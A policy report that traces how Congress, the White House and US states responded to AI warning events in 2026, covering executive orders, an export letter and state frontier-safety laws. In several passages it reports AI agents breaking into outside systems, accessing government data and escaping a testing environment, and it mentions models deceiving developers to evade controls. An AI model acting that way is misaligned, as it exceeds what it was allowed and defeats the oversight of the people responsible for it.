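| Good cause | Issue a rule without prior comment | 57 (vaccine rules, 2021) | Only if a statute covers the subject | Courts; the agency; a new law |
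| Supply-chain exclusion | Keep a firm out of defence contracts | 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | Only in government work | Courts; the Pentagon |
| FTC investigation | Demand documents and testimony | About 9 (document demands, 2026) | Yes, to answer questions | The FTC; courts |

The last column shows the drawback of acting quickly. The veto players who slow a statute down also protect it once it has passed, because repealing it needs their agreement again. An official who acts alone can move faster without their agreement, but the resulting action lacks that protection.

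Courts are the most obvious check, but they usually act after the emergency has begun. The Supreme Court took 69 days to block the vaccine rule for large employers, and the first final ruling in the Pentagon dispute took about six months. Congress sometimes tries to prevent judicial review altogether. The statute behind the designation that Judge Lin struck down bars some lawsuits, but she still reviewed the designation. Another Lawfare article argued that the bar could not protect an action that goes beyond the statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which makes a novel use of an old statute riskier.

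A new president can usually end an order by signing another one. The reporting duty and the AI Diffusion Rule both ended within four months of Trump's return. Presidents can also reverse their own policy alone. The Trump administration rejected export controls on model weights in May 2025, then put controls on two whole models 13 months later.

Congress is the weakest of the three checks while the president who acted is still in office, because that president can veto a bill to cancel the action. Its position improves when an election brings in a new president. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can pass a measure cancelling a recent rule with a simple majority in the Senate and no filibuster. If the new president signs it, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a later law allows it.

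### Are these powers enough for an emergency?

The Center for American Progress and the group Governing for Impact argued that the White House could address AI without a new law by using federal contracts, the Defense Production Act and emergency powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* named the Defense Production Act and export rules among the most promising options, but said that a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation. The June letter supports a narrower claim, that officials can stop access to a dangerous model on the day they decide to. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but complied, because disobeying an export order can be a crime and no court could have settled the matter that evening.

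Other lawyers expect such uses to fail. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that an agency's authority must come from Congress, and that restricting a model's release or online access to it would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. The First Amendment makes such bans very hard to justify. A bill in the US Congress recorded testimony from a 2023 hearing that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. House members called the June letter a significant new application of export controls and asked how it would affect the rest of the industry, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published six days later.

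The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A measure can stay in force for months before a court strikes it down, and the tariffs lasted more than a year. If the danger is a flaw that a developer can fix in three weeks, a legally doubtful letter may be all that officials need. Doubtful legal authority works less well for a lasting duty to test models or report incidents, because developers would have time to sue and a later president could withdraw it.

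Even in the short term, the June letter's effect depended partly on luck. It restricted only foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer with a reliable nationality check could comply with a future letter by cutting off only foreign users. The regulations also exempt software that has already spread widely, so a letter probably couldn't restrict a model whose weights anyone can download.

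The letter also applied to only one company. Spencer Fane, which represented the customer that sued, reports that less capable models reproduced the results that had alarmed officials, but the government did not restrict those models. A rule for every developer with a comparable model would have taken longer to write, because officials would first have had to define which models it covered.

Officials may achieve more by threatening to send a letter than by sending one. When a congressman questioned whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that developers now know BIS can restrict their models if they stay out of the voluntary testing scheme. That threat will work as long as developers believe that a letter would survive in court, or that waiting for a ruling would harm them too much.

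## How did Washington respond to the AI warning events of 2026?

Federal officials responded to the AI warning events of 2026 with an executive order, an industry accord and a task force, all of which a developer can ignore without penalty. By 5 December, 242 days after the first event, Congress had passed no AI safety law. Veto points in Congress partly explain why. But the first setback came inside the White House, where only the president has a formal veto, and people without one helped cause it.

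### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before hackers had a similar tool. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

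A flaw of this kind is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider read its data or take control of it. The program's owner can publish a repair, but each machine stays open to attack until the repair is installed. A model that finds thousands of flaws therefore helps defenders if they get it before attackers do, and helps attackers if both get it at the same time.

Those counts came from the company and its partners. An outside check by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. That lead reasonably counts as a capability jump, but officials had to start work before they had the estimate.

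Mythos alarmed intelligence officials, and the White House changed its tone on AI safety within weeks, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the administration had previously rejected safety as a concern altogether.

### The order Trump postponed and the order he signed

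Officials drafted an executive order that would ask developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. One early outline asked for 90 days of access. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start. He said the order might hurt the American AI industry (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

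Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, phoned Trump that Thursday to lobby him. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build advanced models, and Zuckerberg's, Meta, was on the invitation list. Semafor reported that the lobbying succeeded because they had allies at the National Economic Council, which advises the president on economic policy, and on the vice president's staff. OpenAI supported the order.

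A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason for the cancellation, saying that Trump "just hates regulation". The same source dismissed the order as something "doomers" wanted, and so had a motive to present the cancellation as the president's own idea. The remark is therefore weak evidence that the calls made no difference. The calls probably reminded Trump of an objection he already had.

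Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority, so the callers had stopped a request that companies could have refused.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a narrower version. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme with the following parts:

- The National Security Agency decides, using classified tests, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
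- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
- If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure get an early look.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks obtained the 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary when others in the discussions wanted it mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pressed for the clause stating that nothing in the section on model testing authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

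Under the clause, the order itself creates no licensing power, but agencies keep any power a statute gives them. The letter to Anthropic ten days later relied on one such statute, an export law. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described the clause more broadly, as forbidding agencies to impose licences.

The cut from 90 days to 30 mattered because testers would have a third of the time to find out what a model could do, and they can need most of a month just to work out how to test a new ability. But the 30 days are counted from the release to trusted partners, and a careful developer may wait much longer before a public release. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for eight weeks when Trump signed.

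The order did impose duties on the government. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise the defence of their own networks, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to software flaws. Agencies also had to expand recruitment through the Tech Force, a hiring scheme for technical staff. The scheme had hired just 10 people by late May, according to Defense One.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the testing framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the tests covered or what a developer would be agreeing to by taking part. The government met companies on 4 August to discuss the framework.

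### When the agents did the hacking

The framework's tests were designed for April's danger. They measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, assuming a person directs it. By the time officials finished the tests, AI agents (systems that take many actions on their own to reach a goal) had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A test of hacking skill can show that an agent is able to break into a company, but it cannot show that the agent will stay where its developer put it, which was the problem Representative Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to address after the Hugging Face incident.

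In September the news site Nextgov reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. Then on 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Those months count as the company's disclosure time.

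These events had named victims and got much more attention in Congress than Mythos Preview had. Two senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed the leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The heads of technology companies were also asking for rules.

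### The Senate talks

Nobody outside the negotiations had read the most promising bill. Its three negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, who controlled the floor schedule; Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, who controlled the committee stage; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, who was a link to the Democratic votes needed to end debate.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised the terms of a draft Senate bill, which Reuters had learned from aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. According to Reuters'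 *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

The two main provisions would work at different speeds. A duty of care leaves the company to decide what is safe, and the government objects afterwards if it disagrees. A power to block lets an official intervene before release. The negotiators had not settled how much power the official should have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted government experts to verify and test developers' models.

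Cruz cancelled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold described a dispute over how far the bill should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

Republican leaders gave the negotiators little encouragement. On 14 September Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The next day Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would give up America's lead over China, although the reported Senate draft contained no moratorium. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes John Barrasso, the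 second-ranking Senate Republican, who did not expect a vote. Thune doubted that his own bill would get traction.

Even a deal between the three might not have attracted the seven Democrats that Republicans needed to reach 60 votes. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks and opposed both a light-touch bill and overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Other members had their own bills. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, while the FRONTIER Act had lost support among Democrats and safety advocates because it would block some state laws for three years. Most of these sponsors agreed that Congress should act, but a senator who backed one of the five bills would not necessarily vote for another.

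Everett and Gold judged on 16 September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterm elections (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed this on 29 September. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

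### 29 September

On the day the talks stalled, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked for unanimous consent, the Senate's fastest route, to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes these terms.

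Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. He said it gave too much authority to the board and the department, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that federal standards had to address state laws. He added that Congress should not legislate on AI hastily or behind closed doors, though his own bill had no published text either.

Warner can hardly have expected a major regulatory bill to pass without objection, but his request put an objection on the record and showed how far apart the two sides were on who should judge a model's safety. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, said the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe before then. Otherwise, he thought the subject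 could wait for the lame-duck session, so even a supporter of binding rules did not think the warnings justified an early return.

Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members met the heads of the AI companies over lunch. The meeting produced a one-page accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

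The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only a start. Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, as Basu reports. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump's executive order that day dealt with terminology, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

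Johnson's behaviour fits the war-of-attrition idea that a voluntary deal can prolong an argument over legislation. When reporters outside the White House asked him about legislation, he promoted the industry's statement of principles. He had already opposed regulation two weeks earlier, so the statement did not change his mind, but it gave him something to offer people who wanted a law.

### From the task force to the election

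On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A task force can prepare rules or coordinate agencies, but creating this one imposed no duties on developers.

Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that the industry was already preparing for a Democratic Congress before the November election. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take control in January. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Democrats can therefore claim a mandate to oppose the president more easily than a mandate for any particular AI rule. On 19 November, rival outlines for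 AI legislation emerged in the House. These outlines contain no legal text, so committees cannot mark them up and neither chamber can vote on them.

Trump's position in November was unclear. Early in the month he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

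### The response in days

The table counts from 7 April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Step | Who stopped or weakened it | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 44 | Draft executive order | Trump, after calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | No, even if signed |
| 2 June | 56 | Narrower order signed | Sacks and Baasch | No |
| 12 June | 66 | Export letter to Anthropic | Commerce, which lifted the controls after 18 days | Yes, for one company |
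| 3 August | 118 | Testing framework confirmed as finished | – | No |
| 29 September | 175 | Warner's bill | Cruz | It would have been |
| 29 September | 175 | Industry accord | – | No |
| 4 October | 180 | Task force announced | – | No |
| 14 October | 190 | FTC demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | – | Yes, to hand over documents |

If the June order counts as the first official act, the government took 56 days to respond. The actual delay was probably shorter, because officials had been working on the problem in private. Anthropic, for example, said on 2 June that it had spent several weeks working closely with the US government on Project Glasswing.

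The first binding duty, the export letter, came 66 days after Mythos Preview, but it was really a response to a later model, Fable 5, which had alarmed officials. The government issued the letter three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

By 5 December, the federal government had not imposed a safety duty on frontier developers as a group. It was not close to doing so, since Senate negotiators had not introduced their bill and the House had not gone beyond committee consideration and outlines.

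### Why so little was binding

The number of veto points explains Congress's struggle to pass AI safety rules better than it explains the president's delay. One senator stopped Warner's bill, and Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar knew from the beginning of their talks that they would need Democratic votes. No AI safety bill got as far as a cloture vote, but the 60-vote threshold still mattered because it made a partisan bill pointless. Trump could have signed the May draft without anyone's agreement, yet he took 12 more days to sign a weaker one.

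The president's preferences explain Washington's response better than veto points do. In 2023, under the same institutions, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models. Trump had the same act available after Mythos Preview and chose a voluntary scheme.

The export letter seems to contradict this account, since it was far harsher than anything in the draft Trump had refused to sign. It isn't clear how large a part he played in the letter. But he may object less to using power over a company than to a standing rule that limits his choices as well as the company's. In his September post he argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

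Industry influence fits what happened in the spring but not in the autumn. In May, three people with access to President Trump opposed an order, and he dropped it. But the industry was divided, with OpenAI on the other side, and the side that won was the one that agreed with Trump. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by mid-September the industry was urgently warning of harm and its leaders were asking for regulation. If companies simply got what they asked for, the autumn should have produced a law, but it produced an accord. However, a company can call for rules in public and lobby for weak ones in private, and a lobbyist was involved in the Senate talks.

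The election calendar explains the timing of the Senate's stall. Barrasso blamed a tight schedule, Cruz put off any markup until the lame-duck session, and the war-of-attrition model predicts delay before an election. But the calendar does not explain the cancelled signing, which came more than five months before the election, the changes made in June, or why Congress did so little between April and the August recess. If the calendar had been the main obstacle, a deal should have followed soon after 3 November. None had by 5 December, though a month is a short time to judge by.

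The best explanation is probably that Trump was the most reluctant veto player and that the year's events only partly changed his position. He went from dismissing AI safety to signing an order about it, but he still did not prefer a binding rule to no rule. In that case, the number of other veto players matters little. Republican senators had little reason to spend months on a bill he might veto, especially before an election, and advisers he listened to could weaken a measure without having a vote.

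### What a Democratic Congress can change

From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so Cruz, Guthrie and Johnson will lose the power to stop a bill by never scheduling it. Cantwell, who has asked for strong federal standards and independent testing, is next in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and the others, but the bills could get a markup within weeks of that.

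Cruz will still be able to object to unanimous consent, and Democrats will need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Hawley, who supports mandatory testing before release, would be an obvious first recruit. Finding ten more Republicans willing to vote against a president of their own party would be much harder.

The change of majority therefore affects who writes the proposal more than which proposals can become law. If Trump's ideal point is now 30 on the earlier scale of strictness from 0 to 100, where the current rule is at 25, he would prefer anything between 25 and 35 to the current rule. Under the old leadership, no bill reached him. A Democratic majority could send him one at 35, but he would veto a bill at 60. If his ideal point is below 25, he would not sign any stricter bill on its merits.

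Democrats could try to get round this by combining AI rules with something else the president wants. They could use a limit on state AI laws, which the administration has sought for two years, or the annual defence bill, which would be politically damaging to veto over a single section. Neither route is quick, because the first needs an agreement between senators who disagreed about that same question in September, and the defence bill comes round only once a year.

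Congress can conduct oversight without the president's signature. A committee majority can call hearings and subpoena developers and officials, so the new chairs could demand the testing framework that the White House finished in August. After the next warning event, they could summon a company's executives within days. That would bring the first official act sooner, and it might give a sceptical senator better evidence than the company's own announcement. The developer would still have no new safety duty until Trump signed one or one of his agencies found that an existing power covered the case.

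## Can US states act sooner than Congress?

Illinois enacted safety duties for frontier developers on 6 July 2026, 90 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Congress had passed no AI safety law by December. A state bill can move faster because fewer people can block it. But the Illinois legislature took most of the law's text from laws that other states had passed before the warning event, and developers don't have to comply until January 2027.

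### Fewer obstacles, shorter sessions

At the start of 2026 one party held both chambers and the governorship in almost 40 states. Most state senates can end debate by simple majority, so a party with a narrow lead can pass a bill that would need 60 votes in the US Senate. In Nebraska, though, ending a filibuster takes 33 of the 49 senators.

A governor and legislature from the same party don't always agree. In August 2026 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, asked the Democratic legislature to reduce what utilities pay when their equipment starts wildfires. CalMatters' *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped* (2026) reported that he could not get a deal.

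The calendar is a bigger obstacle in the states than in Congress. Only about ten states have full-time legislatures, and the Texas legislature has a 140-day regular session every other year. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Texas legislators were not due to meet until January 2027. In July an AI system escaped its testing environment and broke into another company's systems, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides). By then the regular sessions in Illinois and New York had ended, and California's was due to end on 31 August. California's deadline for introducing bills had passed in February, although legislators there often get round it by replacing the text of a bill already introduced.

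Governors can veto bills, and most legislatures need two-thirds of each chamber to override. California's legislature has not overridden a veto for more than 40 years. The governor is therefore often the most reluctant person whose agreement a bill needs, even when the same party controls the legislature. Connecticut legislators tried three times to pass a broad AI law. AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026) reports that the governor's office moved from veto concerns to "qualified support" after the sponsor narrowed the bill. It passed on 1 May, five days before the session ended, with protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to The Framework (2026).

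### Routes for urgent laws

An ordinary California law takes effect on the first 1 January that comes at least 90 days after enactment. If the governor signed an AI safety bill on 1 March 2027, developers would not have to comply until 306 days later. An urgency statute takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs votes from two-thirds of all members in each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. It must also include a statement of why it is urgent, and it cannot create a new public office, so an existing agency would have to enforce it.

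The governor can also call a special session without anyone's consent. Legislators must then meet, but they don't have to pass anything. In a special session, committees don't have to wait 30 days before acting on a new bill, a rule that legislators can otherwise waive only by a three-quarters vote. Under the state constitution, laws passed in a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends, except for urgency statutes and a few other kinds of law, which take effect immediately. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports Newsom's view that AI laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but this is true only of those exceptions.

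New York legislators must normally have a bill's final text for three days before they vote, but the governor can waive the wait with a "message of necessity." Governor Andrew Cuomo used one for a gun law after the Sandy Hook shooting of December 2012, and signed the law 32 days after the attack. Congress passed no law in response to the shooting. New York's haste led to a mistake, as the text initially failed to exempt police officers from its limit on magazine size.

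Florida acted even faster after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland on 14 February 2018. Within 23 days, its Republican legislature and governor had raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 and introduced a three-day waiting period. Legislators had an unusual deadline because their session was about to end. A short session can force a decision in this way, but it can also delay a response for months if the event comes just after the session ends.

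Governors can also issue emergency orders without a vote in the legislature, as Gavin Newsom did on 19 March 2020 when he ordered Californians to stay at home. California's emergency law lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify declaring an emergency, so a governor could probably use it if an AI system were attacking hospitals. A worrying test result would be a much weaker basis, because the law requires disaster or extreme peril.

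### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to the industry association CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025).

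Newsom instead asked a group of experts for recommendations, which they published on 17 June 2025, 261 days after the veto. In July, Wiener added transparency rules for frontier developers to another of his bills, SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The legislature passed it in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The longest stage was the wait for the experts' recommendations, and the bill became law 104 days after they published the report.

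SB 53 imposes these main duties:

- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
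- They may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law does not include SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases, its shutdown requirement or its audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. Brookings notes that much of the law requires what large developers already said they did. Newsom's veto therefore delayed California's law by a year and made it considerably less strict, as we would expect from the worked example with a reluctant sceptic.

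### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature took about three months to pass the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, from March to 12 June 2025. The version it passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, about 190 days after it passed. New York legislators can hold a bill for months before sending it to the governor, and both sides use that time to bargain.

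Hochul agreed to sign the act if the legislature amended it the following year to bring it close to California's law. Steptoe (2026) lists both the act and its amendments among the state AI laws enacted by August 2026. The amended act drops the ban on risky releases. It requires developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later violations.

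The RAISE Act's duties take effect on 1 January 2027, 568 days after New York's legislature first voted for them. The longest stage is the delay of more than a year between the governor's signature and the effective date. New York wrote both versions of the act before Mythos Preview and faced no emergency at the time, so the act is better evidence about a governor's bargaining power than about how quickly the state could act in a crisis.

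### What states did after the 2026 warnings

The table again counts from 7 April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Step | Binding on frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 24 | Connecticut legislature passes SB 5 | Only on whistleblowers, and only once in force |
| 6 July | 90 | Illinois governor signs SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 |
| 18 September | 164 | Newsom orders a review of AI safety rules | No |
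| 30 September | 176 | Newsom signs a law on screening orders for synthetic genes | No, it covers gene synthesis companies |
| 18 November | 225 | Newsom's administration recommends shutdown powers | No |

Illinois's SB 315 became the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 in late May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The legislature sent it to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June, and he signed it ten days later. It repeats most of the California and New York duties and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

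It's hard to say how much Mythos Preview contributed. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Illinois modelled the bill on the two earlier laws, and that Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for not passing something similar. The bill might well have passed without any warning event. Legislators could also have had the law take effect on signature, but they gave developers almost six months to prepare, and until January 2028 for the audits.

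That caution was typical. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counted more than 1,500 AI bills in statehouses in 2026. By early August, Steptoe's list of enacted laws restricting developers and deployers had only four entries. Two were the RAISE Act and its amendments, and a third was a Virginia measure for a legislative commission to study independent verification of AI. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that most state AI laws place no mandates on developers.

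California already had a binding law, SB 53, when the warnings came, but it may not have covered them. Under that law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside certain tests and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposed data but hurt nobody might not have counted under either rule.

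On 3 September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws wrote to the frontier developers, calling the summer's incidents a "warning shot". They asked the companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outside checks. According to the California State Senate, the agreement would have companies act immediately while governments catch up. Evidently, even the legislators with the best record on AI safety thought a new law would take too long.

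Newsom's order came 15 days later. It told agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one setting up a system for approving independent organisations that test AI and the other regulating AI auditors. It also asked experts to consider a "kill switch" for dangerous models but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) traces the idea to the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Because the governor was the same and the legislature had already supported the idea, this is an unusually clear case of events changing the position of the most reluctant veto player.

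The experts took another 61 days to make their recommendations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones: mandatory standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. A campaign group, AI Special Session, wanted legislators to impose the cap at once, but the experts proposed only a power to impose it later.

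California had not held a special session by early December. Newsom said he was ready, but legislative leaders had not committed, and he told an audience "I need a partner" (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). Wolffe reports that a new legislature would be sworn in on 7 December and that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, was more likely than Newsom to call a session. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and shutdown authority. Newsom meanwhile planned another order so that agencies could start preparing for laws before they passed. That could shorten the gap between a law's adoption and its enforcement, but it would not bind developers.

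### Attorneys general

State attorneys general can act without waiting for a legislature. State laws against unfair and deceptive business practices give them powers much like the FTC's, and let them ask a judge to stop a practice while the case continues. They could do this within days of a warning event, but would have to show that the company had probably broken an existing law.

State attorneys general have occasionally obtained more than the consumer laws would give them. When OpenAI, then controlled by a charity, announced a restructuring in December 2024, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. In October 2025, 305 days after the announcement, it accepted conditions that let a safety committee of its nonprofit's board halt the release of a model. Most frontier developers are not controlled by a charity, so attorneys general could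 not use their power over charities to impose similar conditions on them.

Frontier laws are easier for attorneys general to enforce. A developer that breaks its own published safety framework violates SB 53, whatever the framework covers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A framework can change without a new law, but the developer writes it, so an attorney general can't use it to demand a precaution the developer never promised.

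### Only one state needs to act

In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, argues that states let people "respond in real time" to AI. Ninety days is slower than that. A better argument for having many legislatures is that a warning event gives each of them a chance to act, and only one has to take it.

Suppose each of ten states has a one-in-ten chance of passing a safety law within three months of an event. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the ten states always made the same decision, the chance would still be 10 per cent. Real states fall between these extremes because they copy each other's bills, federal threats can discourage several at once, and many are out of session at the same time. Many more legislatures could therefore respond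 to a warning event in February than to one in July.

The argument also depends on developers following one state's rules everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws already amount to a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. This is most plausible for duties to publish or test. A safety plan published for California is available to people in Ohio, and a company has little reason to audit a model twice. A state that ordered a model withdrawn might get compliance only within its borders, unless the developer was based there. That exception makes California unusually important, because it is home to 32 of the top 50 private AI companies, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

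### What states lack

California sends its incident reports to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York put its AI office in the department that regulates banks and insurers. Neither state has a laboratory comparable to the federal government's. Both could hire outside experts, and California's new system for independent testers is partly meant to do that, but Tech Jacks Solutions warns that qualified auditors may be scarce.

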